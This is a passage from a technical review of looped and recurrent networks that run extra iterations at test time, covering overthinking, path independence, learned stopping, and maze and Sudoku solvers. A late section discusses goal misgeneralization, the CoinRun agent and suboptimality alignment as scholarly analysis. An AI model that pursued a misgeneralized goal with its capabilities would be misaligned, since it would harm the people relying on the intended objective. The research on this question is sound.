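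The effect is large in their experiments. They trained on paths of 13 vertices, with a hardness of about 5, in graphs of 8,192 vertices. A block trained with 3 loops solved paths of up to 18 vertices. With 4 training loops the limit was 56, with 5 it was 1,000, and with 6 the block solved the longest paths they tried, which had 4,096 vertices. They chose each block's test depth using the test results, so fixing the depth in advance might give worse results. More training loops can also make training fail. From one set of starting weights with γ near 0.96, blocks with up to 4 loops reached the best solution, but blocks with 6 or 8 loops either stayed close to their initial loss or became unstable at every learning rate tried.

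The analysis is exact because it makes strong simplifications. The attention is linear, so it lacks the softmax step that ordinary transformers use to turn scores into proportions. The block has no feed-forward layer or residual connection, and instead rescales every row of the state to sum to 1. Training uses the average loss over the whole distribution of graphs, which must not depend on how the vertices are numbered. The starting weights must be symmetric in the same sense, or a single number would not describe the trained block.

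In one set of experiments, Yang and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions by training all 32,768 weights on a sample of 256 graphs with a standard optimizer. Given enough computation, blocks trained at 4 or 6 loops solved every type of graph in the test collection. However, the starting weights were still close to symmetric and the attention was linear. It is an open question whether networks with softmax attention, or networks trained on other algorithmic tasks, have a similar window.

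## Experiments that run small networks for longer than they were trained

Yang and colleagues could prove which range of depths was useful because a single number described their trained block. Such a proof is impossible for most networks, so researchers train a network at one depth, run it at many others and plot its accuracy. They usually test it on harder problems than those in training, because more iterations can't improve accuracy if the network already solves every problem.

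### From easy problems to hard ones

This line of work began with *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), which used three tasks whose difficulty is easy to grade. In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of bits, and each output bit gives the parity of the number of ones so far. The networks trained on 32-bit strings and were tested on strings of 40 and 44 bits. In the maze task, they had to mark the shortest path, training on 9 × 9 mazes and testing on 13 × 13 ones. In the chess task, they had to find the best move, training on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 for difficulty and testing on 100,000 harder ones. An answer counted only if every part of it was right.

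Each recurrent network had a feedforward counterpart with the same layers but separate weights for each layer. The two kinds performed similarly at equal depth. With 40 layers, the recurrent networks solved 25% of the 40-bit strings and the feedforward ones 22%. With more iterations, the recurrent networks solved more than 90% of the harder strings, while feedforward networks of 132 to 528 layers solved at most 53% of the 40-bit strings. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70% when they ran for five more iterations. The gains on chess were modest.

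The answers at successive iterations looked like steps in a familiar procedure. One network settled the bits of a string in order from first to last. Another, trained to solve small mazes in six iterations, had marked two routes leading from the start by the fourth iteration and only the correct one by the seventh. The answer then stayed correct for two iterations before a few pixels flipped. This had little effect on the published scores because Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the iteration at which the network's confidence was highest. They remarked that a person with extra time does not suddenly get a solved maze wrong.

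### Overthinking and two remedies

A year later Bansal and colleagues, largely the same group, studied this deterioration and named it overthinking. They trained networks of the 2021 design with 30 iterations. Accuracy peaked at 95% after 42 iterations on 48-bit strings and at 86% after 40 iterations on 13 × 13 mazes, then fell steeply on both. Networks trained on 32-bit strings also overthought easier 24-bit strings, which they had solved in fewer iterations than they were trained with.

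Bansal and colleagues suspected two causes. They thought that the latent state gradually loses information about the problem, and that training with a fixed 30 iterations can produce steps that are useful only at a particular point in the run.

Input injection addresses the first cause by stacking the original maze or string onto the latent state as extra channels at each iteration. An added layer then compresses the stack back to the usual size.

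Their training with random numbers of iterations deals with the second, through what they call a progressive loss. With a maximum of 30 iterations, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number n between 0 and 29, and a random number k between 1 and 30 − n.
2. Run the block n times and treat the result as a given starting state, so that training does not adjust the weights on account of these n iterations.
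3. Run the block k more times and compare the answer with the correct one. This gives the progressive loss.
4. Run the network afresh for the full 30 iterations, which gives the ordinary loss.
5. Adjust the weights to lower a weighted sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{progressive}}$$

Accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97% to 90% when n was always set to 0 instead of chosen at random. The best weight α was 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes.

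The table gives the peak accuracy of each version, with the iteration at which it occurred in brackets.

| Test problems | Neither remedy | Progressive loss only | Input injection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-bit strings | 94.6% (42) | 97.7% (27) | 99.97% (46) | 99.96% (26) |
| 512-bit strings | 0% | 11.3% (171) | 96.2% (466) | 97.1% (237) |
| 13 × 13 mazes | 85.6% (40) | 86.1% (38) | 99.9% (94) | 99.9% (70) |
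| 59 × 59 mazes | 0% | 0% | 82.7% (999) | 97.3% (984) |
| Harder chess puzzles | 78.8% (32) | 82.3% (43) | 82.1% (29) | 82.7% (57) |

These figures make the networks look somewhat better than they are. They use the best iteration count for each version, and the averages leave out networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training data, including about half of the chess networks. They also don't show how accuracy changes after its peak. On chess, all the versions except the first have similar figures in the table, but only the one with both remedies kept its accuracy in long runs. The others declined badly after about 70 iterations.

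Of the two remedies, input injection helps more on strings and mazes. A network with both solved an 801 × 801 maze in 20,000 iterations, after training with 30.

Bear and colleagues found that even with input injection, networks become harder to train as the latent state gets narrower, and some trained with few iterations "explode" only on larger problems, which need longer runs. Progressive loss doesn't reliably prevent this. According to *DART* (2026), overthinking can persist in compact networks unless the design constrains the block more directly, as Bear and colleagues do with contractions.

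### Disturbing the latent state midway

A network that keeps its answer for thousands of iterations might be storing a finished solution, or it might be checking the solution against the problem at each step. To find out which, Bansal and colleagues changed the latent state of networks while they were solving 13 × 13 mazes. They swapped it for one from another maze after 50 iterations, added random noise to it, or replaced it with zeros.

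Networks without input injection solved no mazes after any of these disturbances, while those with both remedies solved essentially all of them. The latter took about 22 iterations on average when undisturbed, 25 after the noise, 22 after the zeros and 29 after the exchange. Networks with input injection but no progressive loss also recovered in nearly every case, but they needed 34 to 36 iterations.

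In further tests they changed the problem instead of the state. After 50 iterations they moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start, and the networks with input injection corrected the path within a few iterations. When they flipped one bit of a string that a network had already solved, recovery took longer for bits near the beginning, which affect more of the output.

Without input injection, overwriting the state can make the network work on another maze, but the network still applies the same rule for what counts as a path. Recovery is also weak evidence that this rule is the intended one, because a network that applied a wrong rule at every iteration would return to its wrong answer just as reliably.

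### Path independence

The recoveries suggested a more general property, which Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) called path independence in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. A network is path independent if its long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting state. They hypothesised that, among networks that fit their training data, path-independent ones gain more from additional iterations. They compared this to gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function, where a harder problem only needs more steps. A weather simulation, by contrast, depends on its starting point, and running it for longer does not improve the forecast for a given day.

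To measure the property they introduced the asymptotic alignment score. Write S(x, s) for the latent state that the network reaches after a long run on input x from starting state s. For two inputs, the calculation is:

1. Run both from the usual starting state, here all zeros: a = S(x₁, 0) and b = S(x₂, 0).
2. Run both again, each from the other's final state: a′ = S(x₁, b) and b′ = S(x₂, a).
3. Average the cosine similarities, which compare the directions of two vectors and ignore their lengths:

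$$\text{score} = \tfrac12\big[\cos(a, a') + \cos(b, b')\big]$$

In practice, the test uses larger batches of inputs. The score is 1 if every input returns to its own end point, and lower if the borrowed state still affects where any of them end up. The test resembles the exchange of maze states, but it compares latent states and doesn't require correct answers.

A borrowed state might be an easy test, so Anil and colleagues also used an optimizer to search for starting states that would make the network fail. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 still solved every maze from the worst starting states the search found. A network with a score of 0.32 solved 87% of the mazes from its normal starting state and none from the worst states found for it.

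They then compared networks that differed in depth, learning rate and method of computing the fixed point. When the networks ran for long enough, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate. In general, the path-independent networks kept improving with more iterations, while the others got worse beyond their training depth, even on the kind of problems they had trained on.

The correlation could have a third cause, so the researchers retrained twelve prefix-sum networks in ways meant to change the path-independence score. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both the score and the accuracy, as did varying the number of iterations. Penalizing networks for reaching the same end point from different starts lowered both. The penalty is the more convincing test, because varying the iterations also trains the network directly at several depths, which could improve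 accuracy whether or not path independence is the reason.

A network can be path independent even if its state never stops changing. One maze network's state entered a repeating cycle, and a different cycle under another solver, but the network was more than 99.9% accurate with both. A path-independent network can also perform poorly at its training depth. Some networks trained with only five iterations were inaccurate at that depth but reached perfect accuracy when they ran for much longer.

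By contrast, the one-number network in the previous section would have an alignment score of 1 with a = 0.5, although its limit is a third too large. A high score means that the network has a definite limit for each input, but whether that limit is correct depends on the training. Anil and colleagues found that the score predicts correct answers even for individual inputs, which suggests that the stable limits in their prefix-sum networks were usually correct.

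### Networks that settle and networks that drift

In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) compared many designs under one protocol. All the networks trained with 16 iterations and ran for up to 128, on Sudokus, on finding which points of a graph can be reached, and on binary additions with long carries. The harder test problems required more steps than the easy ones but were the same size. This separates the need for more iterations from the ability to handle a larger image, which the larger mazes in the earlier experiments tested together.

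They sorted the trained networks by what happens to small differences between latent states. From one iteration to the next, the differences shrink in a settling network, grow in a drifting one, and do neither clearly in a marginal one. Of the 164 runs that had learned their task, 17 settled, and none of these lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with extra iterations. By contrast, 30% of the marginal runs and 22% of the drifting runs lost more than 10 points.

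They could also switch this behaviour on and off with a single training-loss penalty on how far the state moves in the last training iteration. Without the penalty, their own design drifted. Its accuracy on harder Sudokus dropped from 34% to 3%. On the graph problems it still reached 97%, but then lost as much as 37 points by iteration 128. Adding the penalty to a plain looped network raised its best accuracy on harder additions from 12% to 88%, with no later decline. Penalising only changes in the answer, which left the latent state free to move, did not produce this benefit.

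Settling kept answers from deteriorating but did not make them correct. The version that settled most strongly scored zero on Sudoku. It lacked the connections along rows, columns and boxes that the puzzle requires, and it converged quickly to wrong answers.

The Tiny Recursive Model is an example of a network that does not settle. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a version of it on very hard Sudokus in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. Accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers of computation and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. The latent state almost stopped changing once a puzzle was solved, then began to change again. Of the puzzles that both this network and the paper's own design solved early on, this network no longer had the right answer to 19.7% after 36 more updates. By contrast, extra iterations kept helping in the work cited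 in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, so the outcome may depend on the version of the model and how it was trained.

Li and colleagues changed how one iteration passes its result to the next. Instead of replacing the old state with the block's output, their network moves part of the way towards it:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + \gamma_k\,\big(f(s_k, x) - s_k\big)$$

Winston and Kolter similarly used shorter steps, but their network learns to set the fraction γ_k, between 0 and 1, for each new output. It takes very small steps once it has solved a puzzle, and it kept all the solutions just mentioned. Its accuracy was 90.9% at the depth where the other network's had fallen to 58.1%, and it continued to improve beyond 20,000 effective steps.

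### Looped transformers that follow chains of facts

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, asked whether extra iterations also help a network to combine facts stored in its weights, rather than solve a problem given entirely in the input, such as a maze or Sudoku. For example, to complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a language model has to retrieve John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. The researchers trained small looped transformers on an artificial world of 200 entities and 10 relations. The input names one entity and a list of relations, and the network must output the entity at the end of the chain without writing down the intermediate ones.

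Training began with single facts and chains of two. Whenever a network reached 95% accuracy on new chains of the current length, Kohli and colleagues added chains one link longer. Some networks each used a fixed number of iterations, from one to eight, throughout training. For another, they drew a random number between two and eight for each batch.

When run for the same number of iterations as in training, all of the networks struggled with chains longer than those they had learned. Extra iterations helped only the networks trained with more than four. To separate the effect of the iterations from that of the training data, Kohli and colleagues also trained networks on the same chains of up to 12 links. A network trained with six iterations could extend to chains of 14 links by running longer, and one trained with eight reached 19. A network trained with random iteration counts also reached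 19. When the curriculum was not limited to 12 links, random counts let the network learn longer chains during training.

The threshold of four probably does not apply to all networks. These networks started training from weights that made the block pass its input through unchanged. Five runs that started from ordinary random weights and trained with five iterations gave very different results. When run for longer, one neither gained nor lost, one gained without a later decline, and three gained to varying degrees and then declined.

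In the main experiments too, accuracy eventually fell or stopped rising. The network trained with random iteration counts did not improve on longer chains beyond 15 iterations. Kohli and colleagues also measured the margin between the scores of the correct entity and its strongest rival. For chains of every length, the margin rose to a peak and then shrank with further iterations, and the peak was lower for longer chains. The decline was slowest in the network trained with random counts. Feeding the input back in at every iteration did not stop the decline, so the network's loss of the original problem cannot fully explain overthinking.

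How the networks fail also varies. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), looped transformers answered questions about paths in graphs perfectly up to 1.6 times the training range, after which their accuracy collapsed. On Boolean logic, the same general design never reached perfect accuracy but still exceeded 90% at 1.75 times the training range.

### Learning when to stop

If the right answer appears at some iteration and later disappears, one could try to stop the network while it still has that answer. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, using networks that recognize objects in blurred or noisy photographs. The networks also learn to tell how many quarter turns a picture has been rotated. The researchers rotate the test pictures themselves, so they know the correct answers to this second task. They run the network for up to 100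 iterations, find the number of iterations at which it judges rotations best, and use that number for recognizing objects.

The stopping point used during training also affects what the network learns. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* compares four ways of choosing it for looped transformers trained on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested on inputs of 20 to 60 symbols. The number of loops was fixed at 20, equal to the input length, chosen at random within five of the input length, or set by the network.

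In the last case, a small added component assigns a probability to each stopping point. During training, the program draws one stopping point from these probabilities, computes the loss there, and makes that choice more likely if the loss was lower than usual. Another term keeps the probabilities spread out, so the network keeps being trained at several depths.

The study measures accuracy in two ways. "Best loop" accuracy counts an answer as correct if it is right at any loop count from 1 to slightly more than the input length. Picking the best loop requires knowing the correct answer, so no real user could achieve this accuracy. "Chosen loop" accuracy uses each method's own stopping rule to choose the loop count.

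| Training loops | Addition, best loop | Addition, chosen loop | Copying, best loop | Copying, chosen loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 62.3% | 33.0% |
| Input length | 22.1% | 14.3% | 68.7% | 43.8% |
| Input length ± 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 55.9% | 54.4% |
| Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 43.2% | 41.3% |

With a constant 20 loops, nearly half of the additions that the network got right at some loop were wrong at the loop whose answer it used. Random stopping almost eliminated these errors, because networks trained at neighbouring depths change their answers less from one depth to the next. Learned stopping gave the best accuracy on addition and two other tasks, including checking nested brackets.

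On copying a string, however, learned stopping had the lowest best-loop accuracy of the four. Its results were also the most consistent, with a standard deviation between training runs of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 13.2 when the loops matched the input length. Training reliably produced a computation that does not extend well to longer strings. Stable answers over many loop counts are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the intended procedure.

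### What accuracy on one task can show

These experiments show that extra iterations can greatly increase competence, and they identify conditions under which the gains last. But even a large gain can be misleading about what the network has learned, as Kohli and colleagues found with an earlier version of their artificial world. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 links seemed to handle chains of 80. The researchers took a chain of 60 links and replaced the network's internal states, one at a time, with states from an unrelated chain. Only replacements near the end of the chain had much effect on the answer. In that world the last few relations often left just one likely entity, and the network had learned to guess the answer from those relations. The researchers removed the shortcut by making each relation pair every entity with a different one, so that the answer depends on the whole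 chain.

The score also depends on which objective the researchers count. On the harder Sudokus of Viakhirev and colleagues, only about 6% of the puzzles had a single solution. Their network reproduced the stored solution in 6.2% of cases but filled in the grid legally in 34%. It therefore almost always failed if the objective was to reproduce the stored solution, but the same outputs show that it had extended its skill to harder puzzles if the objective was to obey the rules of Sudoku.

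A fall in accuracy is even harder to interpret, because all wrong answers count the same. Bansal and colleagues examined the 26 mazes of size 201 × 201 that their network failed to solve. In 20 of them, only one pixel out of more than 160,000 was wrong, and none had more than seven errors. The network was still pursuing the intended objective, but with small mistakes. A network that drew a perfect path to a different square would also have scored zero on these mazes.

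In Li and colleagues' detailed record of the Tiny Recursive Model, the network's behaviour looks more like breakdown than a change of objective. In the second half of the run, the network changed its entries 77 times per puzzle, but the number of wrong cells rose by only 0.21. We would expect a wandering state to produce changes that nearly cancel out, whereas a network working towards a different kind of grid should move steadily away from the correct one. This evidence is indirect, because nobody specified another objective and checked whether it predicted the entries.

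A second task can help in a similar way. The method of Tran and colleagues works only if accuracy at judging rotations and accuracy at recognizing objects rise and fall together. Where both decline at the same iterations, the simplest explanation is that the latent state is losing information in general. If one skill survived while the other disappeared, the result would be more interesting, but it would still not show what the network was doing instead.

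Testing whether more iterations change a network's objective requires cases where different objectives lead to different results. Standard training mazes contain no loops, so several rules for finding a path give the same result. A maze with a loop, or with its start in an unusual place, can make these rules give different results.

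## Experiments with maze solvers that learned the wrong rule

The mazes in the experiments described so far had no loops, and the start was always at a dead end. Knutson and colleagues changed both features in a study first posted in 2024 and published in 2026. They tested two networks that had already been trained on 9 × 9 mazes, each with about 780,000 weights. One was Bansal and colleagues' recurrent network, with input injection and progressive loss, and the other was Anil and colleagues' path-independent equilibrium network.

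### Larger mazes, open starts and loops

The earlier results held on larger mazes of the usual kind. Knutson and colleagues tried 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99, and the recurrent network solved every one with 3,000 iterations. The equilibrium network was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but got worse beyond 59 × 59. Its accuracy was the same after 1,000 iterations as after 3,000, so it had probably settled by 1,000. The solver used to find its fixed point also has a limit on how many states it stores. With a limit of 40, which seems to be the original setting, the network failed on every 49 × 49 maze, so Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000.

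In the next experiment, the start could lie anywhere in the maze. Each maze still had exactly one route from start to goal, so the task was unambiguous. On 9 × 9 mazes, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for the recurrent network and to 0.94 for the equilibrium network, and more iterations did not restore it. Both networks failed more often when the start had more open squares around it. Many of the errors were in the start square or right next to it, although some answers lacked large parts of the path.

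To make loops, Knutson and colleagues took ordinary mazes and opened each remaining wall with a fixed probability, which they call percolation. An ordinary maze has exactly one route between any two squares, so every extra opening creates a loop. They counted any valid path of minimal length as correct, even if it differed from the stored one. Both networks' accuracy still dropped steeply as soon as the probability rose above zero, and running them beyond 30 iterations did not help. In the first version of the paper, Knutson and colleagues report that both networks failed on every maze with a loop because the networks always left the loops in their answers.

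### How dead-end filling works

Dead-end filling, a simple method for solving mazes, makes this mistake. It repeatedly fills in squares that have only one open neighbour until no such squares are left other than the start or the goal. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that filling in a dead end cannot damage the solution, because a path that entered it would have to turn back, and that doing so may make the neighbouring square a new dead end.

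Take a maze with a corridor from the start S to the goal G, and a side branch leading down from the middle. Lines join squares with an opening between them:

```
S - a - b - c - G
        |
        d - e
        |
        f - g
```

In the first round, e and g each have one open neighbour, so the method fills them in. This leaves f with one open neighbour, so the method fills it in during the second round. In the third round it fills in d, leaving only the correct path S, a, b, c, G.

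If the wall between e and g is then opened, the squares d, e, g and f form a loop, and each has at least two open neighbours. The method therefore fills in nothing and returns the entire maze as its answer, although the shortest path has not changed. If the new opening is between c and e instead, the method removes g and f but keeps d and e, so the answer contains both routes from b to c. The method cannot choose between them because it never measures distance.

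This rule suits a recurrent image-processing network because the check on each square uses only its neighbours and is the same in every round. Long side branches take many rounds to fill, which would explain why larger mazes need more iterations. Once no dead ends are left, another round changes nothing, whether or not the remaining squares form a path.

To see how closely the networks followed the rule, Knutson and colleagues programmed dead-end filling and compared its output with theirs on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The recurrent network's output was identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including wrong answers where the rule fails. The equilibrium network's answers often looked similar but lacked some stretches of corridor, so few matched exactly.

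Two systems can give the same answers by different methods, but there is also some evidence about the individual steps. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, describes a recurrent network trained on maze images. At each iteration, the network seems to discard the squares with only one remaining neighbour, apart from the start and goal. This support is not fully independent, since Ivanitskiy also co-wrote the Knutson paper.

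Dead-end filling solves every maze with an open start, but the recurrent network failed on 28% of the 9 × 9 ones. The 98.8% figure therefore describes mazes that start at a dead end. Knutson and colleagues say only that the network has "approximately" learned the rule.

### Latent states that never settle

Bansal and colleagues had suggested that their networks succeed because the latent state converges to a fixed point. To test this, Knutson and colleagues ran both networks for 3,400 iterations on ordinary mazes, 100 of each size, and examined the last 400 latent states using topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a set of points. One tight cluster means the state has settled, while two clusters mean it keeps jumping between two places.

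The equilibrium network settled on every maze. The recurrent network settled on 15 of the 9 × 9 mazes and on none of the larger ones. It usually ended up alternating between two states, which happened on 79 of the 9 × 9 mazes and on at least 95 mazes at each size from 29 × 29 to 59 × 59. In the other cases, its states traced one or two closed curves.

These limit cycles did not harm accuracy. The recurrent network solved all the larger mazes while cycling, whereas the equilibrium network settled on every 69 × 69 maze and still got some wrong. The latent state contains far more numbers than the answer, so many states can read out as the same path. Here the state cycles only among values with the same readout, unlike in the two-number example among the mathematical results, where the output changed as the state cycled.

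If the state alternates between two points, the residual stays at the distance between them, so a program that stops only when the residual approaches zero will never stop. A large residual is also poor evidence that a network is still revising its answer, let alone changing its objective.

### Retraining on mazes with loops

Neither network had seen a loop in training, so their failure on mazes with loops is not very surprising. Knutson and colleagues therefore trained new networks from random starting weights, keeping the mazes at 9 × 9 but opening walls with probabilities from 0 to 0.99. They used the recurrent design, a simplified equilibrium design and, for comparison, an ordinary network with 30 separate layers.

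Raising the probability of opening each wall from 0 to 0.01 greatly increased overall accuracy, especially for the recurrent design. A 9 × 9 maze has 25 rooms and 16 walls between neighbouring rooms that the procedure can open, so at this probability only about 15% of the training mazes contain a loop. A small change in the training levels had a similarly large effect on the CoinRun agent.

*Generalizing with neural networks on mazes* (Knutson, 2025) interprets the jump as a switch in the network's learned algorithm. The joint paper calls it only a possible sign of a switch, and its authors could not identify the new algorithm. As the share of loops in training grew, the networks got better overall but worse at generalizing to larger mazes. The recurrent network trained without loops still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Dead-end filling is wrong for mazes in general, but it works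 on loop-free mazes of any size, and the retrained networks apparently learned no rule that applied as consistently across sizes.

The design of the network also matters. The simplified equilibrium network did better than the other designs on mazes with loops, even when its own training mazes had none. In two examples in the paper, its answers were valid paths, though one was longer than necessary.

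### The same rule in a network with an explicit objective

In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) first learn a function, called the energy, from solved puzzles and then use the iterations to lower its value. In their maze solver, each open square is either on or off, and the energy adds up values for pairs of nearby squares. It has 18 learned numbers. The search begins with every open square on, and each move switches one square if this lowers the energy. The start and goal always stay on.

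The network trained for about an eighth of a second on 1,000 solved mazes without loops, then solved all 1,000 test mazes. Each move turned off one dead-end square, so the network had learned dead-end filling from the solutions alone. The much larger recurrent network had also learned approximately this method from solutions alone.

On every maze that Hoover and colleagues checked, turning off all the optional squares gave a lower energy than the correct path did. The search still finds the path because it starts from the full board and stops at the first arrangement that no single switch can improve. Running it longer after that point changes nothing. An exact solver misses the path because it looks for the lowest energy anywhere.

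This is a small working example of something close to the suboptimality alignment that Hubinger and colleagues described, where good results depend on a limit in the search. Here a better search makes the answer worse, while more iterations of the same search do not change the answer.

Hoover and colleagues then tried the 18-number network on a collection of mazes with loops, and it solved none of the test mazes. Choosing the better side of a loop requires distances to the goal, which the network has nowhere to store. They added 11 more learned numbers and a hidden layer whose values fall with each step away from the goal. The extended network reproduced the recorded shortest path in 999 of 1,000 test mazes.

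### A wrong goal or a missing ability

Knutson and colleagues' revised paper connects its results with goal misgeneralization. The abstract presents this connection as a finding, but the discussion says only that goal misgeneralization "may be the cause" of the failures. Knutson and colleagues also ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data.

There is a reasonable case for the label. The two altered versions of the small maze above separate three candidate objectives:

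| Candidate objective | No loop | e and g joined | c and e joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the shortest path | S a b c G | S a b c G | S a b c G |
| Mark every square on some route that never revisits a square | S a b c G | S a b c G | S a b c G, d e |
| Mark every square that dead-end filling leaves | S a b c G | S a b c G, d e f g | S a b c G, d e |

Mazes with loops are therefore conflict cases. In them, the recurrent network fills in the dead ends correctly, even at sizes far beyond those in training, and the third objective, dead-end filling, predicts nearly all of its answers. This close agreement counts against the second objective, "show all the routes", even though that objective would be more natural, since a designer might accept it as a version of the task. Showing all the routes would exclude loops that hang off the side of the route, which dead-end filling keeps.

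The recurrent maze network's failure may not count as goal misgeneralization, because Shah and colleagues require that the system still be capable of the intended task. The CoinRun agent met this condition, since it only needed to run and jump to reach the moved coin, and it could do both. Nobody has shown that the maze network can find a shortest path around a loop. If it works by filling in dead ends, it lacks the distance information it would need. Hoover and colleagues' network failed for this reason, and giving it distances fixed the problem. The maze network's failure therefore looks like a lack of ability.

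The retraining experiment can't settle whether the original network could already solve mazes with loops, because Knutson and colleagues trained new networks from scratch. If training the original network on a few mazes with loops had quickly corrected it without harming its performance on large mazes, this would have suggested that it already had the ability. They found that a different training set produces a different network, which would also be expected if the original network lacked the skill.

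It is also hard to separate the network's abilities from its goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction, in which capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works and goals to the reward function. But the maze networks learned from pictures of solutions, and they take no actions and receive no reward. The recurrent network could loosely be called a learned optimizer, since it connects whichever two squares carry the start and goal colours. However, only those two squares can vary in its target, and dead-end filling never compares possible paths, so the network is a poor model for a system that searches for ways to achieve an aim.

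Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while a lack of capability leads only to accidents. A network that leaves loops in a drawing of a maze is much closer to the second case.

In the first version of their paper, Knutson and colleagues had offered another interpretation, that loops make the task ill-posed because the networks had learned to find the only path and there was no longer only one. A person might sensibly decide to look for the shortest path, or for any path. This is a fair point about loops on the route, but a loop in a side branch leaves only one route that never revisits a square. The interpretation also can't explain the failures on mazes with an open start. Every objective in the table requires the same output on those mazes, so a wrong objective can't explain the failures and they must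 be failures of competence.

Errors look different when a network pursues the right objective imperfectly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) examines 33 wrong answers that another kind of solver gave on mazes with loops, in six runs of 1,000 mazes each. In 31 of them, the solver drew a proper path from start to goal that was longer than the shortest one, usually by two steps. The recurrent network of Bansal and colleagues instead drew figures that are not paths. "Wrong rule" is therefore a good description of what that network learned, and it is safer than "wrong goal", which would imply an ability that nobody has demonstrated.

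Extra iterations had the same effect whichever of these descriptions we choose. The recurrent network could use 3,000 iterations on a 99 × 99 maze, which had many dead ends to fill. On a maze with a loop, its output stopped changing within 30 iterations and still contained the loop.

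## Studies of the internal states of puzzle solvers

On mazes with loops, the recurrent maze solver gave the same kind of wrong answer however long it ran. By contrast, the same Sudoku solver can reach either the right grid or a wrong one for the same puzzle, depending on its starting latent state. To find out why, several groups have followed the latent state through whole runs and mapped where it settles.

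### Two solvers and how they are trained

Most of this work uses two recurrent reasoners, the Tiny Recursive Model and its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues published in 2025. HRM has 27 million parameters and two latent states, each with its own four-layer transformer. The low-level network updates its state twice, using the puzzle and both states, and then the high-level network updates its own state once. Two such rounds make a segment, and HRM runs for up to 16 segments. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that the two states can be explained without a hierarchy, with the high-level state as the current draft of the answer and the low-level state as working memory. The Tiny Recursive Model's design is based on this interpretation.

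Training scores the answer after every segment and adjusts the weights immediately. The next segment starts from the state in which the previous one ended. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) compared several ways of training such a network on hard Sudokus. The network solved 51.8% of the test puzzles when training scored only the final answer, and 74.7% when training scored the answer and adjusted the weights after every segment.

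HRM also takes a shortcut in training by adjusting its weights based on only the last two of the six network evaluations in a segment. This is justified if the latent state has nearly reached a fixed point by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that the residuals in the HRM paper stay well above zero. Training the Tiny Recursive Model through a full round of updates, without the shortcut, raised its accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

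These figures are for Sudoku-Extreme, a puzzle collection released with HRM. It has about 1,000 training puzzles, which researchers rearrange to create more, and about 423,000 test puzzles. Each puzzle has one solution, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. HRM solved 55.0%.

### Correct answers that do not last

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether HRM stays at a solution once it has found one. On the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, it kept the solution through the remaining segments. They then made very easy puzzles by erasing one row, or even one cell, from a completed grid. HRM kept a stable answer on only about 75% of these. In some runs it had the right grid for the first two segments and then changed correct cells to wrong ones. In others it never found the right grid, although only one cell was missing. The design doesn't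 force the network to keep the digits it has been given, so it can overwrite those too.

Ren and Liu attribute the failures on simple puzzles to HRM's training. All the training puzzles were extremely hard, and the shortcut trains each segment more or less separately to solve them, so HRM got little training in leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. When they added an easier copy of every training puzzle, with some of the hidden digits filled in, the failures disappeared. Accuracy on the hard test puzzles also rose, from 55.0% to 59.9%.

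This is a case of overthinking, but the extra iterations are only part of the cause, because the same network, run for the same number of segments, kept its solutions to the hard puzzles it had been trained for. Failure on unfamiliar inputs adequately explains the lost solutions, and there is no sign that HRM was working towards a different kind of grid.

### Sudden solutions and rival attractors

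Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from one segment to the next. Ren and Liu found that on a single puzzle, the error drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches it. The average is smooth because the error falls to zero at different times on different puzzles.

They projected the latent states onto a plane and sorted the runs into four types. Some runs reach the solution within a few segments. Others stay near one place for a long time and then jump to the solution. Some failed runs wander or oscillate without settling, and others converge to a fixed point that decodes to an incorrect grid.

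Ren and Liu took one puzzle that HRM solved after a long delay and started the network from many points on the plane. They found two attractors, one right and one wrong, with a clear boundary between them. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started nearer the right attractor, but when it started nearer the wrong one, it stayed there for many segments, sometimes permanently. A network without randomness cannot leave an attractor once its state is being drawn into it, so in the runs where HRM did escape, the "wrong attractor" was probably a region where the state moves very slowly.

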